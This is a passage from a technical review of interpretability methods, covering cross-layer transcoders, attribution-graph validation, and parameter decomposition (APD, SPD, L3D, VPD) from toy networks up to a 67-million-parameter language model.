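Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to depart from the original network's computation, because one latent can write the results of several steps. Suppose a network turns "Dallas" into "Texas" at one layer and "Texas" into "Austin" at the next. Ordinary transcoders would need one latent at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder could use a single latent that fires on "Dallas", writes "Texas" at the first layer and writes "Austin" at the second. On this text the reconstruction is just as good and the L0 is lower, but the transcoder no longer derives "Austin" from "Texas". If someone replaced "Texas" with "California" between the two layers, the network would write "Sacramento", while the single latent would still write "Austin".

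*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a critique from 2026, found this behaviour in a toy network whose circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder represented a circuit with several steps as a sum of one-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In real language models, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes led to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour, though the disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong. The authors call the language-model evidence preliminary, and the work came out of a one-week research sprint.

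Ameisen and colleagues had recognised the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not. They write that if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph's shorter explanation is unfaithful.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

The main defence of circuit tracing is that researchers treat its graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of latents in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and Haiku then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, Haiku answered "Sacramento".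 This is good evidence for the intermediate step through Texas, since a model that used only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin should have still answered "Austin".

Some tests were only partly successful. For the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph contained one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. In a study of rhyming poems, the researchers found latents for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacked latents for some of the words.

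The way the tests are run can also favour the graph. Researchers often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original strength, not just to zero, before the output changed much. They usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. When they change one latent, its direct effect on another can match the graph by construction, because the calculation uses the same fixed directions. The informative predictions are about effects further downstream, especially on the model's output.

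Two broader measurements used the 18-layer model. In the first, Ameisen and colleagues switched off, one at a time, every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72. The comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, and some of the agreement probably comes from direct effects that had to match.

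The second test was more demanding. The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which leaves at least 36% of the squared length of the shift unpredicted. Agreement fell considerably over further layers. One likely reason is that the error nodes are constants. If a change to the prompt's representation would have altered the missing 0.2 in the original model, the local model still uses the old value. Larger transcoders had smaller reconstruction errors, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the shifts and much worse at predicting their size.

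Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Decode and Google DeepMind have since published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that cross-layer transcoders could replace the MLP layers of an image-recognition model while preserving its accuracy on tasks it had not been trained for. That is a better match than the 50% for the 18-layer language model, but accuracy depends only on outputs, so it doesn't test how the replacement model computes them.

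*DifFRACT* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. It replaces 32 MLP layers with transcoders at once, without adding back any errors, and compares the result with the original model on 512 prompts. The transcoders had smaller errors when processing the prompt's text than when processing the image. The paper attributes this to the text side mostly passing the prompt's features along, while the image side does most of the combining of text and image.

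## Recovering known mechanisms from the weights of toy networks

Parameter decomposition splits a layer's weights into a sum of components, whereas a transcoder replaces the layer. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three conditions for a good split. The components must add up to the original weights, the network must need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each must be as simple as possible. They call components that meet these conditions the network's mechanisms. They started with toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew.

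### Three features in two dimensions

Consider a network like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses its inputs into h = Wx and recovers them as ReLU(Wᵀh). Suppose it stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. W then has one column for each feature:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the second feature is present, at strength 1, h is the second column and Wᵀh is (−0.5, 1, −0.5). The ReLU removes the negative values, so the output is (0, 1, 0), as it should be.

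The standard way to split a matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses it as a sum of rank-one matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. SVD never gives more pieces than the matrix's rank, which is two here because W writes to only two dimensions. One possible result is a piece that writes the first coordinate of h and a piece that writes the second. The second feature needs both pieces. Without the piece for the second coordinate, the second and third features would both give h = (−0.5, 0). Braun and colleagues note that non-negative matrix factorisation, another common method, has the same limit.

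The network has three mechanisms, one for each column of W. Each is a rank-one matrix with that column in place and zeros elsewhere, so it maps one input to that input's direction. The matrices sum to W exactly. When only the second feature is present, the other two matrices multiply inputs that are zero, and the ReLU removes what they would add to the output. The three matrices are perpendicular in the six-dimensional space of possible values for W's six entries, although the three columns can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

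### Ruling out false decompositions

Weight components can be meaningless even if they sum exactly to the original weights and each input needs only a few of them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, and someone splits this weight into 2 + 2 − 2, claiming that the layer uses the first component on half of the inputs and the second on the other half. The sum is correct and one component is enough for every input, but the layer treats all inputs alike. The −2 only makes the total correct. Braun and colleagues point out that the same trick would let a set of unrelated networks, each good at one task, count as the components of a network that can do all the tasks.

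They therefore require that the components an input doesn't need can be ablated in any combination and by any amount without changing the output. In the example, the split fails because ablating only the third component leaves 2 + 2 = 4, and ablating only the second leaves 2 − 2 = 0. The three columns of W pass because the output for the second feature stays at (0, 1, 0) however much the other two columns are ablated.

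The simplicity condition determines when two pieces should count as one. Braun and colleagues derive it from the number of bits needed to describe what the network uses on an input:

cost of an active component = log₂(C) + α × rank

C is the number of components and α is the number of bits used for each rank-one piece. With 1,024 components and α = 8, one rank-one component takes 10 + 8 = 18 bits and two take 36. If the two are merged into one rank-two component, it takes 26 bits whenever the network needs either. Merging therefore uses fewer bits on average if the network needs both on more than about 44% of the inputs where it needs at least one. A larger α favours smaller components, so the researcher's choice of α partly determines how finely the network is divided.

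### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Testing every combination of ablations would take far too much compute. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method Braun and colleagues introduced, estimates each component's importance from gradients instead. It trains the components with three losses:

- The **faithfulness loss** is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
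- The **minimality loss** compares the original output with the output of a network built from only the k components that seem most important.
- The **simplicity loss** penalises the strengths of the rank-one pieces within each active component, which pushes components to use few pieces in few layers.

Gradients can be a poor estimate of a component's importance, because they measure the effect of small changes. Suppose an output is capped at 1, and a component raises the value before the cap far above 1. Changing the component slightly leaves the output at 1, so its estimated importance is zero, although removing it would bring the output down to 0.

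APD worked well on networks that stored 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 features in 10. For each column of the weight matrix W, it found a component that pointed in almost exactly the same direction but was about 0.9 times as long. The components still added up to W because small parts of each column were in other components.

A harder case was a network that had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to contribute to several functions. APD began with 130 components because some die during training, as SAE latents do. It found a component for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues then removed half the components at random. The output changed only slightly if they kept the component for the active input, but a lot if they removed it. Some components also computed part of a second function, and removing those caused errors when that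 function's input was active.

Braun and colleagues also spread the 50 neurons over two layers. APD found components that spanned both layers, which is impossible for a method that analyzes one layer at a time, but more of the components mixed two functions than when the neurons were in one layer. APD performed worst on a network whose weights the researchers had set by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, each with its own switch. Small changes to the settings gave very different results. The published decomposition was the best of many runs, and it still put some weights in the wrong component.

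The most troublesome setting was k, the average number of active components. In the 100-function network, an average of one input was active at a time. With k = 1.28, APD nearly always had more active components than it needed, and it used the extra ones to split single functions across several components. With k = 1, it split functions less, but more components computed two functions. In a language model, nobody would know the right k in advance.

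APD also needs a lot of memory, since each component is as large as the whole network. Splitting a network with a million weights into a thousand components means training a billion numbers. In the worst case, the memory needed grows with the square of the network's size.

### Random ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both the full-sized components and the gradient estimates. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

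W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads its input along the direction v and writes its output along the direction u. Unlike in SVD, the number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of W. For a matrix with 50 rows and 1,000 columns, describing a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000. If a mechanism has a rank above one or spans several layers, researchers have to assemble it afterwards from subcomponents that are active together.

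SPD also learns how much each input needs each subcomponent. A very small network takes the strength of the activation along v and predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on. With g = 0, it can end up anywhere between off and fully on. The network must give its original output despite these random changes, and a penalty on g pushes the importance of every subcomponent towards zero. A subcomponent can therefore keep a high importance only if ablating it would harm the output.

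This catches the false split of 2 into 2 + 2 − 2. If SPD gives the first component an importance of 1 and the others 0, the layer's weight becomes 2 + 2r₂ − 2r₃, which varies randomly between 0 and 4. Giving all three an importance of 1 would avoid these errors, but the penalty would be three times that of a single component of 2.

The table compares the two methods on the networks with superposition. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between each column of W and the closest component, and length is the component's length relative to that column's.

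| Network | APD similarity | APD length | SPD similarity | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD got rid of the shrinkage. APD's simplicity loss penalises the size of a component's weights, just as the older SAE penalty acts on the strength of latents. SPD penalises only importance, so a subcomponent can reach the right size without a larger penalty. SPD also needed less tuning. For the smaller network, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 subcomponents, and training reduced all but the five correct ones to almost nothing.

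SPD also worked on a network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons in three layers, while APD had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers. But in the networks with several layers, SPD's results depended on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the subcomponents into mechanisms by eye, which was easy only because they knew which groups to expect.

### Layers that only copy

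Feature splitting should be less of a problem for parameter decomposition than for SAEs and transcoders. For a layer that only copies its input, a transcoder can keep adding narrower latents, but the number of parameter components can't keep growing in this way because they have to sum to the layer's weights.

The three features at 120 degrees show why. Suppose the next layer copies the two-dimensional vector h, and we split its weight matrix into three components that each copy one feature. At full strength, the components would add up to 1.5 times that matrix. Scaling each to two-thirds corrects the sum, but then each component copies only two-thirds of its own feature, and the other two supply the rest. Copying any one feature would therefore take all three components, although two are enough to copy any vector in the plane.

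Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a copying layer into the middle of the two networks with superposition. SPD split this layer into two subcomponents in the smaller network and ten in the larger one, matching the number of dimensions, and almost all of them were important on every input. SPD still recovered the columns of W, while APD failed to find the right mechanisms.

The exact sum also limits what parameter decomposition can separate. The matrices that SPD split into more pieces than their rank all had a nearly separate direction for each feature on at least their input or output side. In the three-feature network, for example, each feature enters W as its own coordinate. A matrix in a language model may have superposition on both sides. These toy networks don't show whether such a matrix would split into many mechanisms or remain largely whole, like the copying layer.

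### When the expected answer changed

The correct decomposition of the 100-function network turned out to be only partly known. The network's first weight matrix maps the inputs to the neurons, and its second maps the neurons' activations to the output. Both methods split the first matrix into one piece per function. But APD split the second matrix into about 100 components, while SPD found 50 subcomponents in it that seemed to be active together on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues count these as a single component of rank 50.

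Before running SPD, they did not know which of these answers to expect. They now consider APD's answer an error caused by a bad choice of k, because SPD reproduced the network's computation more cleanly and with less shrinkage. They are probably right, but SPD's answer depended on a setting too. When the penalty on importance was too high, SPD also divided the second matrix into roughly one piece per function. Reconstruction errors rose at the same time, which would warn a researcher who didn't know the answer. When the penalty was too low, several subcomponents in the first matrix responded to the same input. That would be harder to recognize as an error without knowing that only one should respond.

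Success on these networks shows that the correct decomposition scores well on SPD's losses and that training can find it. That isn't trivial, since most of the SAE types that Korznikov and colleagues tried on artificial data missed most of the features, though their test was much larger. But the toy networks favoured the method because their designers gave each one separate tasks and inputs that rarely occurred together, so there were separate mechanisms to find.

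Whether a language model's weights are a sum of such mechanisms is a separate question, and Braun and colleagues say only experiments can answer it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that one would first have to accept that non-toy networks have true mechanisms.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) is an alternative method that doesn't require an exact sum. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, start with the network's outputs on two randomly chosen inputs. They calculate how changing each weight would move the first output towards or away from the second. The result is a gradient, which is a direction in the space of all the weights. L3D learns a set of simpler directions, a few of which should be enough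 to rebuild the gradient for any pair of inputs.

On the network with 5 features in 2 dimensions, L3D found the right directions, though its average error in reconstructing the gradients was 19%. On another network, with 10 inputs and 5 hidden units, the error was 6.4%. When a network had to square each of five inputs, L3D found one direction for each square, but the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues think much of that error came from a setting that allowed less than one direction per input on average.

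L3D was also tested on one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories. With 100 directions, the error was 40%, but most directions seemed to have an interpretable role. One mattered most after "Thank", where the model predicts "you".

L3D's directions show which changes to the weights would affect an output, but together they don't explain the weights themselves. The method also relies on gradients, so it has the same weakness as APD, though this did little harm in the squaring network. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights a long way in one direction, the matching output still changed far more than the others, but they don't know whether the same would hold for every circuit in a larger model.

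### From toys to GPT-2 Small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to text. The original version predicts a subcomponent's importance from the activation at a single point. But in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for understanding "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer to the network that predicts importance, so the prediction can depend on the surrounding tokens.

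The first toy network was a transformer with two attention layers, trained on a task like completing "Aunt" with "Sally" when "Aunt Sally" has appeared earlier. Each sequence contained a special marker at a random position and again at the end, and the network had to output the token that followed the first marker. This required two steps. The first layer had to record, at the position after the first marker, that the previous token was the marker. The second layer had to attend from the final marker to that position and copy the token there. Researchers call the attention pattern in the second step an induction head.

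SPD recovered both steps. Each attention layer has a query matrix and a key matrix, which together determine how much each token attends to the others, and a value matrix, which determines what information is passed between them. Five of the six matrices in the two layers needed only one subcomponent each, which was active mainly at the expected token. The sixth, the second layer's value matrix, passes on the token's identity and needed 11 subcomponents, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because the network has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which takes more than one direction.

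Even in a model this simple, a nearly perfect output did not guarantee the same steps inside the network. With only the important subcomponents, the output's KL divergence from the original was about 0.0001, but the divergence between the attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer, compared with 0.002 in the second. Some of this difference may be harmless. When the subcomponent that looks for the marker is off at a token, that token attends evenly to all tokens, which may not affect the answer.

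For GPT-2 Small, Christensen and Smith used two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. The model correctly predicts the last word of each. Most of the weights are unnecessary for so little text, so SPD could use the spare subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the right answer. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith often replaced only some of the decomposed layers during training, so that each replaced layer had to work with the original ones.

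SPD needed 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Christensen and Smith removed these directions from GPT-2's original weights. Each removal made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other. Lowering the probability of "basketball" as far as possible required removing the directions for both parts of Bryant's name. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked the reverse question about the most famous athlete in golf.

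Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where GPT-2 stores these facts. The edits show that the directions matter for the facts, which is weaker than showing that the facts are stored there. Earlier work that they cite found that editing a fact can succeed in a place where the network doesn't store it. Two sentences are also too few to show what else the subcomponents do. The "Woods" subcomponent might contribute to every fact GPT-2 stores about Tiger Woods, or to many other surnames. Christensen and Smith tried the edits on 100 other facts to check that they weren't specific to one example, but they did not decompose the model on ordinary text.

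They describe the experiment as a decomposition of GPT-2 Small, while *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says it covered a single layer. The paper also notes that nobody had yet tested an SPD decomposition against ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible, which is a stricter test than random ablations.

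## Decomposing the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., April 2026) extended parameter decomposition from toy networks to a complete language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on SPD. Both methods split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and learn how important each one is on each token. The main difference is that SPD tested its subcomponents only with random ablations, while VPD also searches for the ablations that do the most damage.

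The model is a four-layer transformer that the researchers trained on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. VPD decomposed six matrices in each layer, four in attention and two in the MLP. These 24 matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. VPD did not decompose the other weights, which convert tokens into vectors and back.

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were still in use at the end of training, and an average token needed 205 of them. Singular value decomposition would split the same matrices into up to 18,432 pieces, but a typical token would use nearly all of them.

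### The five losses

VPD trains the subcomponents and their importances together by minimising a sum of five terms:

0.5 × (output error under the worst ablations found)
+ 0.5 × (output error under random ablations)
+ 0.0002 × (importance penalty)
+ 0.0001 × (frequency penalty)
+ 10⁷ × (size of the leftover weights)

The first two terms measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's. As in SPD, an ablation can reduce a subcomponent's strength to any value between its importance and 1.

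The importance penalty is the sum of g^p over all subcomponents and tokens, where g is the importance. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4. At p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty, but at p = 0.4 it adds about 0.4. By the end of training, the penalty is close to a count of the subcomponents each token needs.

The frequency penalty is there because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to do one job when the activation pointed along the direction they read and another when it pointed the opposite way. The importance penalty does not favour separating the two jobs, because it is 512 both for one subcomponent that matters fully on 512 tokens in a batch and for two that each matter fully on 256. The frequency penalty is s × log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that matters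 on s tokens. This comes to about 4,600 for the single subcomponent and 4,100 for the pair, so training favours the split.

The last term keeps the sum of each matrix's subcomponents close to the original weights. VPD treats any remaining difference as an extra component, so the total always equals the original matrix. But this extra component always has an importance of zero, so the model has to work without it.

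### Why the ablations are adversarial

Suppose two subcomponents contribute +5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once would treat both as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the output by 5. Under VPD's stricter rule, both are important because the model depends on each while the other is present.

Random ablations would detect this pair, but they can miss the same problem when it is spread across many subcomponents. Suppose 50 subcomponents contribute +0.1 each and another 50 contribute −0.1 each. With random strengths between 0 and 1, the errors mostly cancel, leaving the total typically off by about 0.3. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones shifts the total by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random ablations alone, they could find ablations that made the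 model's predictions worse than random guessing.

VPD uses gradient ascent to search for ablations that increase the output error. It calculates how the error would change if each unimportant subcomponent were slightly stronger or weaker, adjusts all their strengths in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. To save compute during training, it carries the strengths over from one batch to the next and adjusts them three times per training step.

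The weaker test would accept a lookup table. For each text in the training data, someone could invent a set of weights that gives the right output on that text, and call it a component with an importance of 1 on that text and 0 on all others. One more component could make the sum match the original weights. Each text would then need only one component, and removing all the others together would leave the output unchanged. Yet the components would reveal nothing about how the model works, because someone could invent them by looking only at its outputs. The lookup table fails when the other components are partly on, for the same reason as the earlier split of 2 into 2 + 2 − 2.

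Passing the stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains its output on another. If the unimportant subcomponents are harmless in any combination, a model that contains both sets should still give about the right output on both texts. With the lookup table, adding the second text's component would ruin the output on the first.

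### A six-part explanation that failed the test

The prompt "The princess lost" shows how much the choice of test can matter. The model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would keep this prediction. When it only had to survive removing all the others at once, six subcomponents were enough. Four carried the information that a princess is female to the next token, and two responded to the verb and made a pronoun more likely.

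These six were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model, and they still worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But under the worst ablations of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six could not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. When the search included random and adversarial ablations, it kept 150 subcomponents, and "her" still had a probability of 0.443 under adversarial ablation.

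In a second example, the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to closing the angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing certain second-layer attention subcomponents from the model reduced this to 0.015. Removing the same ones from the 158 subcomponents that explained the prediction had no visible effect when everything outside the explanation was fully off, but under adversarial ablations the probability fell to 0.021. A researcher who tested only with everything else fully off would have wrongly concluded that these subcomponents were unnecessary.

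Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much of the earlier research that looks for small circuits by removing everything else. Their two examples are a good reason to repeat some of that work with stricter tests, but don't show how often it would fail them.

### When an attack is too strong

An unrestricted adversary would also reject good decompositions. In a model with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little interference. If 50 of them each add +0.1 and another 50 each add −0.1, the interference cancels, and it seems reasonable to call all 100 unimportant. But an adversary could remove the negative half and shift the output by 5, as in the earlier example.

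Interference changes from one input to the next, while a flaw in the decomposition should appear on many inputs. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore made the adversary use the same ablations for every text in a batch. Ablations that exploit interference on one text will then have little effect on the others.

This doesn't settle how long the adversary should be allowed to search. The paper suggests that a decomposition should at least withstand the ablations people would want to make in practice, such as removing everything a model knows about biology. A decomposition that does so could fail under a contrived ablation without causing much trouble.

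### How much the decomposition loses

The table shows the model's loss when different parts of the decomposition are left on. Every row except the first omits the leftover weights.

| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones fully, the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
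| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the subcomponents closely match the original weights. Using all of them raises the loss by only 0.01, although even this corresponds to nearly a fifth of the training compute. The loss rises by 0.23 when each token is explained using only the few subcomponents that have any importance for it, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth.

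The supposedly unimportant subcomponents still contribute to the model's performance. Random ablation, which on average leaves an entirely unimportant subcomponent at half strength, gives a loss of 2.84. Removing these subcomponents completely raises the loss to 2.94, which would not happen if they had no effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they could get almost perfect predictions from the important subcomponents by training for that directly. They chose not to, because the lookup table would also do well by that measure.

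VPD recovers 8% to 27% of the training compute, depending on the ablation, compared with 10% for the GPT-4 autoencoder. The researchers consider this favourable because VPD replaced weights throughout the model, while the autoencoder replaced activations at one layer. But the comparison assumes that the two models were trained about equally efficiently. GPT-4 is also much larger, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models were harder to reconstruct.

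The decomposition withstands a short adversarial search for harmful ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, but fails completely under a longer one. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 1.35 after 40, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of only about 8, so some of these ablations make the model's predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

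Some of this failure may be the harmless kind, in which the adversary exploits noise. But the adversary had to use the same ablations for all 128 texts in the batch, which should have made exploiting noise harder. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much greater robustness is possible, and they are unsure whether this decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model.

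### Comparison with transcoders

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, whether they measured sparsity by active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, or the total number of weights in the active units.

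Two differences in training favoured VPD in this test. VPD trained on the model's final output, which is also what the test measured, while the transcoders trained to match the output of each MLP layer. VPD also processed about 13 billion tokens in training, compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

The researchers corrected for the first difference by training new transcoders on the final output. During training, each transcoder can receive either the clean activation from the original model or one that already contains the errors of earlier transcoders. It can also be trained while the other three MLP layers stay in place. The table shows the rise in loss for ordinary transcoders and for VPD.

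| Replacement | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer had the best trade-off. The best transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained for, but much worse under others. A transcoder trained on altered activations apparently learns to correct the errors of the transcoders before it. When those errors are absent, its corrections introduce new ones. The original MLP layer makes no such corrections, so this is another case of matching the output through a different computation.

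VPD's stability is evidence that it stays closer to the model's own computation. Its subcomponents are parts of the original matrices, and it keeps the original nonlinearities. But the stability may also come from VPD's more varied training, in which each step ablated a different selection of matrices by different amounts. Transcoders trained under a mixture of conditions might be more stable too, but the comparison didn't include any.

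The two methods produced about equally interpretable units. A language model was given several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way and better than those trained on the final output. They reached this level only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, which greatly improved the scores and hardly changes the model's loss.

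This test depends on when a unit is active, not on what it does, as was the case for the SAEs with shuffled decoders. In VPD, a separate network predicts when a subcomponent matters. A good score therefore shows that these predictions follow recognisable patterns in the text, but it is weak evidence about whether the weights inside the subcomponent are right.

### Stable numbers, unstable directions

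Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether VPD splits its subcomponents when it has more of them available. They trained it with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the sparsity and loss stayed roughly the same. This count is not directly comparable with the figure of about 10,000 because the researchers used a different counting method. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

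This agrees with the result on the toy network, where SPD did not keep dividing a layer that only copies its input. In one apparent exception, SPD divided a matrix too finely when the penalty on importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues have since found that most of this excess division came from letting subcomponents take slightly negative strengths, and it largely disappeared when they changed that.

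A second measurement is less convincing. For each unit in a small dictionary, the researchers counted the units in a large one that wrote in a similar direction (cosine similarity above 0.5). In the small transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match, compared with only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. But two runs of VPD often learn different directions, so many subcomponents may have had no match at all.

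The disagreement is clear from runs that differed only in their random seed. For each subcomponent in one run, the researchers found the most similar one in another:

| Method | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transcoder, standard training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.61 |
| Ordinary transcoder, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.35 |
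| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

The last figure is lower because a whole subcomponent matches only if both of its directions do. If two subcomponents have a similarity of 0.5 in the direction they read and 0.5 in the direction they write, their overall similarity is 0.25. Untrained subcomponents scored far lower than VPD's, at 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents. Still, if the model had one correct set of mechanisms and VPD found it, the runs should agree much more closely.

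Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct set of subcomponents. Neural networks can often reach the same result in many ways, and there may also be many equally faithful ways to divide up their weights. That is possible, but it would weaken the idea that VPD discovers the model's mechanisms. A researcher who names a subcomponent and explains its role would be describing one of many possible divisions, and another run might not produce that subcomponent.

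### Attention to the previous token

Attention has been difficult for transcoders, and the attribution graphs in the previous cases mostly treated it as fixed. VPD decomposes attention matrices the same way it decomposes the others. Each attention layer in this model runs six heads in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens attend to which, and VPD doesn't assume that each behaviour belongs to one head.

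In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would usually call it the previous-token head, but several others in the layer also attend strongly to recent tokens. VPD represented most of this behaviour with one subcomponent in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. Both have substantial weights in several heads, and they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

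The weights show how this pair produces attention to nearby tokens. A query subcomponent reads the direction v_q and writes u_q, and a key subcomponent reads v_k and writes u_k. In each head, the pair adds the following amount to the score that determines how much a token attends to an earlier one:

(v_q · x) × (u_q · R u_k) × (v_k · x′)

Here x is the activation of the attending token, and x′ is the activation of the earlier token. R is a rotation whose angle grows with the distance between the two tokens. The first and last factors depend on the text, but the middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so researchers can calculate it without running the model.

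For example, suppose u_q and u_k are both (1, 0), and R turns vectors by 40 degrees for each token of distance. The middle factor is then 0.77 one token back, 0.17 two tokens back and −0.5 three tokens back. The real model combines many rotations at different speeds, but Bushnaq and colleagues found the same overall pattern for this pair, with strong positive values at short distances and weak or negative ones further back.

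When they removed the query subcomponent from the model, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown it. Removing any other query subcomponent did not visibly change the average attention pattern. This is good evidence that the pair is responsible for the behaviour, and that studying heads one at a time would have split one behaviour into several pieces.

In a second behaviour, the same query subcomponent interacts with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and common connecting words, on about 16% of tokens. This pair makes tokens attend to the most recent boundary in the text, which is sometimes far back. A subcomponent can thus be part of several behaviours and need not be a mechanism by itself.

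The number of possible interactions is also manageable. The layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs. When researchers divided attention among transcoder latents, a single head could have 40,000 pairs for two tokens, though that model was much larger.

The analysis only partly explains what this attention is for. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from the previous token, but the evidence for this is weak, and the researchers did not trace how later layers use that information. They also suspect that VPD decomposed the second layer less well than the others. The second layer has only 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each other layer, and the subcomponents in its MLP interact with one another unusually often.

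### Rewriting how the model completes emoticons

If a subcomponent is a real part of the model, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Changing what the model predicts after every colon would not work, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

VPD found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers edited one of them. They kept the direction it reads, which determines when it responds, and replaced the direction it writes with a multiple of the direction that promotes the token "o". The edit worked without further training.

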